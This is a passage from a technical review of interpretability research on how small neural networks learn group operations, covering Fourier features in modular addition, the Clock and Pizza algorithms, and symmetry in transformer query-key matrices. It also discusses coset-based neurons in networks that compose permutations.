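cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

so the signal is weaker when a and b are far apart on the circle. Summing over all frequencies gives false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer 2 scores 1.25, the doubles 3 and 1 score 0.375 each, and the other candidates score −0.5. The lead is 0.875 instead of 3.5, although larger weights can magnify it. With separate input weights and independent phases, the unwanted terms average to zero and only ½cos(w(a + b − c)) is left.

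The spread of phases also reflects the task's symmetry. Adding s to both inputs has the same effect on a neuron as changing its phase from φ to φ + ws. If the phases are evenly spread, another neuron already has approximately that phase, so the shift exchanges neurons within the group. Such a layer therefore contains both single irreps and orbits of copies.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained by itself on this task need not learn a single frequency. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that many neurons in narrow layers had small secondary frequencies, which became rarer as they widened the layer.

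### The Clock and the Pizza

The same circles allow more than one way of computing the sum. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had attention fixed to weight the tokens equally, which removes attention's ability to multiply. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but the paper concluded that they used the circles differently.

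They call the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the Clock, because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. Their alternative, the Pizza, starts by averaging the two points. The midpoint between a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network has to work out which line it is. Two things complicate this. The line's angle is half of w(a + b), and a negative first factor puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and does not change when the point moves to the opposite side. Two ReLU neurons are enough to produce an absolute value. The resulting score is

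|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs.

That factor is the Pizza's weakness. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about their sum. Modulo 7, the pairs (1, 1), (4, 5), (0, 2) and (3, 6) all add up to 2. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for every pair, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. Several circles can compensate for one another, since the Pizza's score for (3, 6) is 0.90 at frequency 2.

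Zhong and colleagues devised two tests based on these formulas:

| Test | What it measures | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Whether a small change to either input's embedding affects a score in the same way | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | How much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation among all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |

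The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradients with respect to them are symmetric. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the gradients generally differ. A low distance irrelevance means that a − b largely determines the score, as expected from the Pizza's extra factor.

A third experiment kept only some of the circles in the embeddings. The fixed-attention network answered 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, while the ordinary network reached 100 per cent with three. For each single circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

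Zhong and colleagues also trained many transformers with attention between fixed and ordinary. As attention was strengthened toward ordinary, the test results changed abruptly from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and the change happened at a higher strength in wider networks. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

Those comparisons covered only networks with circular embeddings. Only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers met their criterion for circularity, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. The criterion is strict because it requires the four main directions of variation in the embeddings to be almost pure waves. A network whose directions each mix two frequencies would fail it, so these percentages do not measure how many networks lacked Fourier structure altogether.

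### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They liken it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number modulo 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder specifies a coset, and the answer is the one number that belongs to all the cosets.

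A neuron with a frequency that divides the modulus can respond to exact cosets. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. Modulo 67, the wave doesn't repeat exactly within the 67 numbers, but the neuron still responds similarly to numbers that lie close together on the frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such numbers an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the output layer combines the results.

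They found that a wave in a plus a wave of the same frequency in b described the first-layer neurons well in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. This is a general template, so networks may still carry out the steps differently, which is consistent with the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the two kinds of transformer have nearly the same internal geometry. They proved that the phases of the neurons at one frequency determine the shape of those neurons' joint responses before the ReLU. If each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, the responses to all input pairs lie on a flat disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. If the two phases are independent, the responses lie on a torus in four dimensions, with one circle for each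 input. Neither shape is the single circle on which the Clock would place the sums.

The trained networks fitted this prediction. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variance within a frequency in both the Clock and Pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead had four equally important dimensions, as a torus requires. Across hundreds of further training runs, neurons in both kinds of transformer responded most strongly to input pairs (a, b) in which a was close to b, and the distributions for the two kinds were almost indistinguishable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

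The disagreement arises partly because the studies looked at different sides of the neurons. Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in the neurons' outputs, whereas McCracken and colleagues found sums of waves in the inputs. Both can be right, because applying a ReLU to a sum of waves creates products. The original Clock network was also a mixture, since its attention multiplied waves at only two of its five key frequencies.

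A network without attention could also look like a Clock on the distance test. If its two inputs have independent phases, its scores should hardly depend on a − b. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks trained on addition modulo 31. Such values are evidence against the Pizza, but they do not show that a network multiplies through attention.

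The test does detect a difference in symmetry. In the Clock, raising a by one and lowering b by one, which preserves the sum, leaves all the scores unchanged. In the Pizza, the correct answer still scores highest, but its margin changes. So two networks with perfect accuracy can differ in how completely their scores respect the task's symmetry.

The evidence now favours a shared first step, in which neurons add waves of the same frequency, over two unrelated algorithms. The scores still differ, and whether the differences amount to separate algorithms depends partly on how finely one defines an algorithm. Papers still vary in how they use the terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) treats the Clock and the Pizza as separate solutions, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the transformer of Nanda and colleagues as a Clock. *Attacking the Representation Manifold*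 builds on the torus account to predict which small changes to the embeddings will cause errors. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that language models also use the Clock.

### Which frequencies appear

Nanda and colleagues repeated their main experiment with four other random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices. All five networks used the same algorithm, but with different key frequencies:

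| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Nothing in the task favors one of these frequencies over another. If we multiply every number by 3 modulo 113, all true sums remain true, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but each wave changes its frequency. Since 113 is prime, some multiplier turns any given nonzero frequency into any other. With one-hot inputs, which frequencies the network learns must therefore depend on the starting weights, the selection of training pairs or other chance factors in training.

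The starting weights strongly affect which frequencies a network keeps. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that a frequency was more likely to survive in the embeddings if it was strong at the start or had a large initial gradient, meaning that training pushed harder on it. He et al. saw a similar competition inside single neurons, where the winning frequency tended to start out large, with its input and output phases nearly aligned.

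Frequencies are interchangeable only for some moduli and some kinds of input. Modulo 66, no multiplier turns frequency 11 into frequency 1, and McCracken and colleagues found that all their architectures favoured frequencies with exact cosets. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a network received numbers modulo 20 as shifted copies of a fixed pattern, made of waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest frequency first and the others in turn, so its frequencies depended on how the numbers were encoded as well as on the task.

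A few frequencies are enough even for a large modulus. McCracken and colleagues proved a bound for the case where the frequencies are chosen at random and each answer's score is a sum of cosines, one per frequency. By their formula, six frequencies modulo 113 give at least a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so 13 frequencies give the same guarantee for a modulus of one million.

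The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its design. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer use all the available frequencies, about half as many as the modulus. Adding either a trainable embedding table or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful, though the researchers do not know why. Recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another, also use few frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports between six and eight, depending on the run.

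*Grokking Can Be Steered* compared a standard learning rule with one that equalises how much credit different parts of the network receive. Under both rules, removing the strongest frequencies hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random, but networks trained with the equalising rule spread their dependence over more frequencies.

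## Swapping inputs: commutativity and symmetric matrices

An operation, such as clock addition, is commutative if swapping its two inputs never changes the answer. The symmetry group has only two transformations, the swap and "no change". The simplest way this symmetry can show up in the weights is as a symmetric matrix, which equals its own mirror image across the diagonal.

### The transpose argument

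Suppose a network gives two input vectors a and b the score aᵀMb, where M is a square matrix of weights. Written out, the score is the sum of all the products aᵢMᵢⱼbⱼ. Swapping the inputs turns it into bᵀMa, which is the same number as aᵀMᵀb. Here Mᵀ is the transpose of M, the matrix with rows and columns exchanged. If the swap never changes the score, then

aᵀ(M − Mᵀ)b = 0 for all a and b.

Let a have a single 1 in place i and b a single 1 in place j, with zeros elsewhere. The condition then reduces to Mᵢⱼ = Mⱼᵢ. This holds for every i and j, so M = Mᵀ, and M is symmetric. If the swap must instead reverse the sign of the score, as it does for a − b, the same steps give M = −Mᵀ, and M is skew-symmetric.

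Every square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part S = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and a skew-symmetric part N = (M − Mᵀ)/2. For example, if M has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), then S has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and N has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| M | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| S | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| N | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

For a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), M gives a score of 2, and after the swap it gives 0. The symmetric part contributes 1 both times, while the skew-symmetric part contributes 1 and then −1.

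The argument applies only to inputs that the network can receive. If the second coordinate of every input is zero, the matrix M above gives the score a₁b₁, which is commutative even though M is not symmetric. Trained embeddings often occupy few directions. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, six frequencies dominated the embeddings, or about 12 directions out of 128. A test for symmetry should therefore examine M along the directions that the embeddings occupy.

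### Commutative layers made of non-commutative neurons

A layer of neurons can be commutative although none of its neurons is. Take a neuron for modular addition with separate weights for its two inputs, cos(wa + φ₁) and cos(wb + φ₂), where w = 2πk/p as before. If the neuron squares the sum of the two, its output is

(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))² = (1 + cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂)) · (1 + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)).

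The first factor depends only on a + b and is commutative. The second depends on a − b, and swapping the inputs changes it by

2 sin(w(a − b)) · sin(φ₁ − φ₂).

This is zero for all inputs only if the two phases are equal or half a turn apart. On a twelve-hour clock at frequency 1, for example, a neuron with φ₁ = 90 degrees and φ₂ = 0 outputs 4 for the input (9, 0) but 0 for (0, 9).

A second neuron with the phases exchanged outputs 0 for (9, 0) and 4 for (0, 9). In trained networks the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases, so both neurons would have the same output weights. Together they would contribute 4 for either order of the inputs. Swapping the inputs turns each neuron into the other, so the two form an orbit under the swap.

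Exact partners are unlikely when training starts from random weights, but a large layer can do without them. To see why, multiply the neuron's output by its weight for answer c, cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂), and average over neurons whose phases are independent and evenly spread. The factor containing a − b averages to 1. The other factor, multiplied by the output weight, averages to

½cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is commutative. We can average the two factors separately because a wave in φ₁ + φ₂ times a wave in φ₁ − φ₂ always averages to zero.

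With finitely many neurons the cancellation is imperfect, and the error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Swapping the inputs typically changes the right answer's score by about a fifth of its size with 100 neurons at one frequency, and by about a fiftieth with 10,000. The network can still answer correctly in both orders, because the right answer only needs to have the highest score each time.

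*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) constructs weights of this kind by hand. Each neuron has two input phases and one output phase, linked by a constraint. The constraint leaves an extra phase in every output term except the one for a + b − c, so only that term remains after summing. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives a related calculation for the ReLU, in which each neuron contributes an independent random amount between −2 and 2 to a candidate's score. The average over a wide layer therefore stays close to its expected value.

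A search for symmetric neurons would therefore find few in such a network, which could lead to the wrong conclusion that the network had not learned commutativity. A test for commutativity has to compare the summed scores for (a, b) and (b, a), or look for pairs of neurons with exchanged phases.

### Symmetry that the architecture supplies

The opposite mistake is to credit training with a symmetry the network had from the start, such as the one produced by adding two embeddings from a shared table. In the squared neuron above, sharing the table makes φ₁ equal to φ₂, so every neuron is commutative on its own, even with random weights.

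The control is to run the same test on the untrained network. This matters for the Pizza algorithm because Zhong and colleagues found almost perfectly symmetric gradients in a transformer whose attention was fixed to weight all tokens equally, so much of that symmetry came from the design. A network with separate embedding tables for its two inputs provides a stronger test. With random weights, its scores for (a, b) and (b, a) are unrelated, so any agreement between them after training was learned from the task.

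Attention heads normally have separate query and key weights, but some designs save memory by using the same weights W for both. The query-key matrix is then WWᵀ, which is always symmetric. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) points out that a token's score for attending to itself also can't be negative, because it is a squared length. Symmetric matrices in general don't have this restriction. Placing a fixed skew-symmetric matrix between the two copies of W allows negative and direction-dependent scores again.

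A network with built-in commutativity cannot reach full accuracy on a non-commutative group. The six permutations of three objects form 36 ordered pairs, and in 18 of them the order makes no difference. In the other 18, "a then b" and "b then a" have different correct answers, but the network gives the same answer to both, so it can be right on at most half of these pairs. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 27 out of 36, or 75 per cent. For the 120 permutations of five objects, where a much smaller share of pairs commute, the ceiling is about 53 per cent.

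Such a task requires the network to treat its two inputs differently, so He and colleagues gave each input its own table. They proved that training aligns the tables with the output weights. For the irrep that a neuron learns, the Fourier coefficient of its output weights becomes proportional to the right input's coefficient times the left input's. If the group is commutative, these coefficients are complex numbers, and multiplying them adds their phases, so the order doesn't matter. In a non-commutative group some of the coefficients are matrices, so swapping the two inputs generally changes the product.

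### Query-key matrices in language models

In a language model's attention, token i attends to token j with the score xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' vectors and M is the query-key matrix. If M is symmetric, swapping the two tokens leaves the score unchanged. In general, the symmetric part of M measures mutual similarity, and the skew-symmetric part makes the score depend on which token attends to which. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) uses this split to look for causes of false statements by models that process both images and text.

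Language is not commutative. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) gives the example that a bank can approve a loan, but a loan can't approve a bank. A symmetric score records that the two words belong together but not which one acts on the other. Separate query and key weights let the model represent that direction.

According to *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025), whether training uses that freedom depends on the objective. The paper compares two ways of training a transformer. Encoder-only models such as BERT learn to fill in missing words from the words on both sides (bidirectional training). Decoder-only models such as GPT learn to predict the next token from the earlier ones (autoregressive training), and a causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

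The explanation starts from a single step of gradient descent. When token j helps to predict token i, the step adds a multiple of the matrix xᵢxⱼᵀ to M. For xᵢ = (1, 2) and xⱼ = (3, 1), this matrix has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). If token i also helps to predict token j, the step adds a multiple of the transpose, with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). If the multiples are equal, the two matrices add up to a symmetric matrix, with rows (6, 7) and (7, 4). Bidirectional training uses pairs of words in both directions, while autoregressive training uses each pair in only one.

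The derivation simplifies real training by leaving out the softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, and by treating M as if training adjusted it directly. Actual training adjusts the query and key weights separately, which multiplies xᵢxⱼᵀ by further matrices on one side or the other.

The two multiples also need not be equal. If they are βᵢⱼ and βⱼᵢ, the pair contributes

(βᵢⱼ + βⱼᵢ) · S + (βᵢⱼ − βⱼᵢ) · N,

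where S and N are now the symmetric and skew-symmetric parts of xᵢxⱼᵀ. Saponati and colleagues assume that the multiples have the same sign and similar sizes, meaning that each word is about as useful for predicting the other. Their theorem depends on this assumption, and they do not prove it. In addition, BERT-style training hides only some of the words at a time, and a pair counts in both directions at once only if both words are hidden. By their estimate this applies to about a quarter of the updates at the usual masking rates of 15 to 30 per cent. The imbalance should shrink over many passes, since training hides different words each time and either word of a pair may be the missing one.

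Saponati and colleagues predict that autoregressive training makes a few columns of M grow much longer than the rest, while the rows stay more even in length. A long column k means that coordinate k of the attended token strongly affects the score, whichever token is attending. They base this prediction on how often a word serves as context. In a ten-word sequence, the third word helps predict seven later words, but only two words help predict it. Under their assumptions about the embeddings, serving as context lengthens a typical column more than a typical row.

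This part of the theory is weaker. Each prediction of one word from another uses one word as context and one as target, so the two totals are equal over a whole text. A bias arises only for words that tend to occur early in a sequence, and Saponati and colleagues note that it vanishes if all words are independent and equally likely at every position. Their proof also has a step in which row lengths vary more than column lengths, which by their own lemma would lead to long rows instead of long columns. The case for dominant columns therefore rests mainly on measurements. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) also disputes that the causal mask is sufficient, arguing that the mask makes a model directional in use but does not impose a direction during pretraining.

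### Two scores for a matrix

To test their predictions, Saponati and colleagues defined a symmetry score,

s = 2 · (‖S‖² − ‖N‖²) / ‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) has ‖S‖² = 4, ‖N‖² = 2 and ‖M‖² = 6, so its score is 2/3.

The factor of 2 appears to be a mistake, because it gives a symmetric matrix a score of 2 and a skew-symmetric one a score of −2, while Saponati and colleagues give the range as −1 to 1. Removing the factor produces the stated range and a score of 1/3 for the example. The score then equals the cosine similarity between M and its transpose, so it is close to zero for a large random matrix. The factor doesn't affect comparisons between models, but it does change how much symmetry a given score represents.

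The directionality score compares unusually long rows with unusually long columns:

d = (r − c) / (r + c).

Here c is the total length of the outlying columns, meaning those longer than the average column by more than a chosen number of standard deviations, and r is the same quantity for rows. The score is −1 if only columns are outliers and 1 if only rows are. At −0.5, the outlying columns have three times the total length of the outlying rows.

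Saponati and colleagues add up the query-key matrices of all the attention heads in a layer to get one matrix per layer. As with the neurons for modular addition, the sum can be symmetric even if its parts are not. For example, if one head has the matrix M and another has Mᵀ, their sum is symmetric for any M. A high score for a layer is therefore not evidence about how any single head attends.

### Reading the objective from published models

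Saponati and colleagues computed both scores for dozens of published models and took the median across each model's layers. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Fill in missing words | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| ALBERT-base | Fill in missing words | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| BERT-base | Fill in missing words | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | Fill in missing words | 0.49 | −0.12 |
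| ModernBERT-base | Fill in missing words | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | Predict the next token | 0.19 | −0.51 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Predict the next token | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| GPT-2 | Predict the next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA3.1-405B | Predict the next token | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | Predict the next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

A symmetry score cutoff of 0.2 correctly separates the two kinds of training for every language model in the full list except ModernBERT, a recent encoder. So we can usually tell which kind of training a model had from its weights alone, without running any text through it, even for a model with 405 billion parameters. We can't tell from the score what the training text was about or what the model can do.

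Directionality separates decoders from encoders less reliably. Decoders tend to have more negative scores, but BERT-tiny, an encoder, has the most negative score, and LLaMA2-13B scores about the same as many encoders. The list also includes LLaMA3-8B twice, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

These models differ in more than their objective. In Llama 3 and Mistral, which have symmetry scores of almost exactly zero, several query heads share one set of key weights. Many recent models, including ModernBERT, also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position, so the product of the query and key weights no longer determines the attention score by itself. Either feature might lower the symmetry score. BERT-base and GPT-2 are a fairer comparison because they are similar in size and have neither feature. Their symmetry scores are still far apart, at 0.51 and 0.15.

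Image and audio models showed the same difference in symmetry between encoders and decoders. So did models like T5, which read the input with an encoder and write the output with a decoder. In the T5-like models, the encoder and decoder did not differ noticeably in directionality.

### Training the same network both ways

The best evidence that the objective causes the difference comes from models that Saponati and colleagues trained themselves. They trained models with BERT's 12-layer architecture either to fill in the 15 per cent of tokens that were hidden or to predict the next token. The symmetry and directionality scores both started near zero. On each of three text collections, the model that filled in hidden tokens became more symmetric, and the model that predicted the next token had the more negative directionality score, though the gap in directionality was smaller on two of them.

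In the encoder, late layers became more symmetric than early ones and settled sooner. Symmetry stayed low in the decoder, and its middle layers developed strong skew-symmetric parts. The encoder and decoder differed in both objective and causal masking, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either.

Saponati and colleagues then asked whether starting with symmetric matrices helps an encoder learn. They set the key weights equal to the query weights at the start and let training change them freely. The speed-up in the table is the share of training that the symmetric start saved in reaching the ordinary model's final loss.

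| Model and text | Loss, ordinary start | Loss, symmetric start | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 layers, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers, Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 layers, Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 layers, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers, Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The benefit was smaller in the 12-layer model, which gained nothing on Jigsaw, a small dataset of online comments. A later web summary of *The underlying structures of self-attention* adds a 24-layer model trained on Red Pajama, whose loss fell from 0.209 to 0.189. The summary's table lists the speed-up as 34 per cent, but its text says 44 per cent. The initially symmetric matrices became less symmetric during training but ended more symmetric than those initialized in the ordinary way.

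Symmetry itself may not have produced the speed-up. Equal query and key weights also prevent negative self-scores at the start, so tokens initially tend to attend to themselves and to similar tokens. Saponati and colleagues cite earlier work by Trockman and Kolter, who improved image classifiers by starting with query-key matrices close to the identity matrix. They count this as support because the identity matrix is symmetric, but that matrix also gives every token a positive self-score. Testing a symmetric start that allows negative self-scores would distinguish the two explanations.

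Later work bears on these results only indirectly. The Institute of Neuroinformatics' *Symmetric and Directional Structures in Vision and Diffusion Transformers* is a proposal for a student project that would extend the measurements to more image models. In *Attention Geometry*, Candanedo (2026) restricted the scores that next-token models could use. A model whose scores came from a symmetric distance between tokens did worse than one with ordinary attention, while a model with an additional directed part came close to ordinary attention. Candanedo trained each version only once. The causal mask also gave even the symmetric version some information about direction, so the comparison measures only what directed scores add to a model that already has the mask.

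## Permutation groups and other non-commutative operations

Multiplying numbers gives the same result in either order, so numbers cannot represent an operation in which order matters, but matrices can. Every non-commutative group therefore has at least one irrep whose matrices are larger than 1 × 1, and a network could compose the group's elements by multiplying these matrices.

### One product worked through

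The six permutations of three objects have an irrep on the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. Here s swaps the first two places, t swaps the last two, and ts means "s first, then t", so that permutations and matrices multiply in the same order. With axes along (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2), the matrices are as follows.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(s) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
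| ρ(t) | (½, √3/2) | (√3/2, −½) |
| ρ(t)ρ(s) | (−½, √3/2) | (−√3/2, −½) |
| ρ(s)ρ(t) | (−½, −√3/2) | (√3/2, −½) |

The two swaps are reflections of the plane. Their product is a rotation by 240 degrees if s comes first and by 120 degrees if t comes first. These rotations represent the two cyclic shifts, ABC to BCA and ABC to CAB.

To turn the product ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab) into an answer, we can multiply it by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and take the trace. This gives the character of abc⁻¹. If c is the correct answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, where the character is largest. For a = t and b = s, the correct answer is BCA, and the scores are:

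| Candidate c | BCA | Each swap | No change | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The plane alone is enough to identify the answer because it is faithful, meaning that different permutations have different matrices. The sign is not faithful and on its own leaves three permutations tied, but adding it to the plane raises the correct answer's lead from 2 to 3. The trace is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), so the output layer can compute it. Only the product ρ(a)ρ(b) needs the nonlinear neurons.

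### Evidence for matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a trained network's embeddings supply the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), its hidden layer multiplies them, and its output layer computes the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹ for every candidate answer c. The Clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

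They tested the proposal on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 corners, all permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects (those made of an even number of swaps). For each group they trained one-layer transformers and networks with one hidden layer, using four random seeds for each design.

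Their main example was a network with 128 hidden neurons that composed permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which give 14,400 ordered pairs, and the network trained on 40 per cent of these pairs. This group has seven irreps, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The network used two of them, the sign irrep and the standard irrep. The standard irrep acts on lists of five numbers that sum to zero and corresponds to the plane for three objects.

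The embeddings occupied only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrices. The same dimensions accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the output weights. Of the 128 neurons, 119 carried only the standard irrep, seven carried only the sign, and two were never active.

The characters of the two irreps also explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores, and keeping only the part they explained lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The fit was looser for other groups. In one-hidden-layer networks trained on the symmetry group of the 59-sided polygon, characters explained only 49 to 57 per cent of the variance. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the rest to ReLU neurons multiplying imperfectly.

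They then deleted parts of the hidden layer's activity. Removing the part that depended on the standard irrep of ab raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that comes from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the parts that depended on only one input made no difference.

For the sign, we can see how the neurons multiply. If x and y are each 1 or −1, then

|x + y| − |x − y| = 2xy,

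and two ReLU neurons can produce each absolute value. The standard irrep is harder. Chughtai and colleagues gave a way for four neurons to multiply two matrix entries if each is −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices entry by entry takes 64 such products, or 256 neurons, and the network had only 119 for this irrep. They suspected a more economical method but did not identify one.

The deletion experiment does not fill this gap, because a hidden layer can contain matrix entries of irreps at ab without multiplying matrices. By the group Fourier transform, any function of ab is a combination of such entries, so any hidden layer that combines its inputs into something that depends on their product will contain them.

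### Whether different runs learn the same thing

Chughtai and colleagues studied whether networks trained on the same task converge on the same solution, an idea called universality. They distinguish a strong form, in which every network learns the same features, from a weak form, in which every network learns features from the same family. Their results support the weak form and are evidence against the strong one.

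All the networks appeared to use irreps, but they differed in which ones. Across 50 runs on permutations of five objects, most networks learned the sign and the standard irrep. Some learned one of the 5 × 5 irreps or the other 4 × 4 irrep, which is the standard one with the sign reversed for odd permutations. None learned the 6 × 6 irrep. For addition modulo 113, the four one-hidden-layer networks each used between 10 and 15 frequencies. Transformers used fewer irreps than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

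The size of the matrices did not fully predict which irreps the networks learned. Some networks learned 5 × 5 irreps although a 4 × 4 irrep is enough to solve the task. Networks also learned the standard irrep more often than its sign-reversed version, which has the same size and would give a lower loss for the same total weight.

### Neurons that follow cosets

Chughtai and colleagues plotted the embeddings of their main network in two dimensions and found that the points clustered by cosets of a 12-element subgroup. They were unsure whether this was meaningful because the subgroup varied between runs. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) based a rival explanation on cosets. They trained 128 networks of the same design on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups (156 for five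 objects and 1,455 for six) for the one whose cosets best matched the neuron's input weights. Nearly every neuron gave almost the same weight to all permutations in a coset.

An important example is the subgroup of permutations that leave one object in place. Its cosets sort permutations by where they send that object, or by which object they bring to a given place. A neuron can use these cosets to test whether ab moves the object in place 1 to place 3. This happens if b moves the object from place 1 to an intermediate place and a moves whatever is there to place 3.

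Suppose places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1. The neuron takes the value of the place whose object a sends to place 3, and subtracts the value of the place to which b sends the object in place 1. The difference is zero exactly when the two places are the same. If b = s and a = t, both are place 2, so the difference is 0, and ab moves A to place 3. In the opposite order, a = s leaves place 3 alone and b = t leaves place 1 alone, so the difference is −1 − 1 = −2, and A does not end up in place 3.

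The ReLU turns −2 into 0, so this neuron alone would miss the second case, but another neuron with all its input signs reversed outputs 2. An active neuron is evidence that A has not reached place 3, and its output weights lower the score of every candidate that would put A there. With one such pair of neurons for each of the nine combinations of starting place and final place, the network lowers the score of every wrong answer but not the right one. Five objects require 25 combinations.

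Stander and colleagues found neurons of this type in every network, often mixed with neurons for other subgroups. When they removed the neurons without clear coset structure from the 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects, accuracy did not change in 126 of them. It fell to 98 per cent in one of the other two and 99 per cent in the other.

They also altered the networks in ways that should or should not matter if the coset explanation is right. For example, reversing the sign of both embeddings should do no harm, because a difference of zero stays zero, while reversing only one should ruin the comparison. All the predictions held. However, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the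 whole group, so these networks cannot be using cosets.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
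| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect on both tasks. Stander and colleagues had found it especially telling that the absolute value lowered the loss, but it also lowered the loss for the task modulo 53. The tests could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them supports it only weakly.

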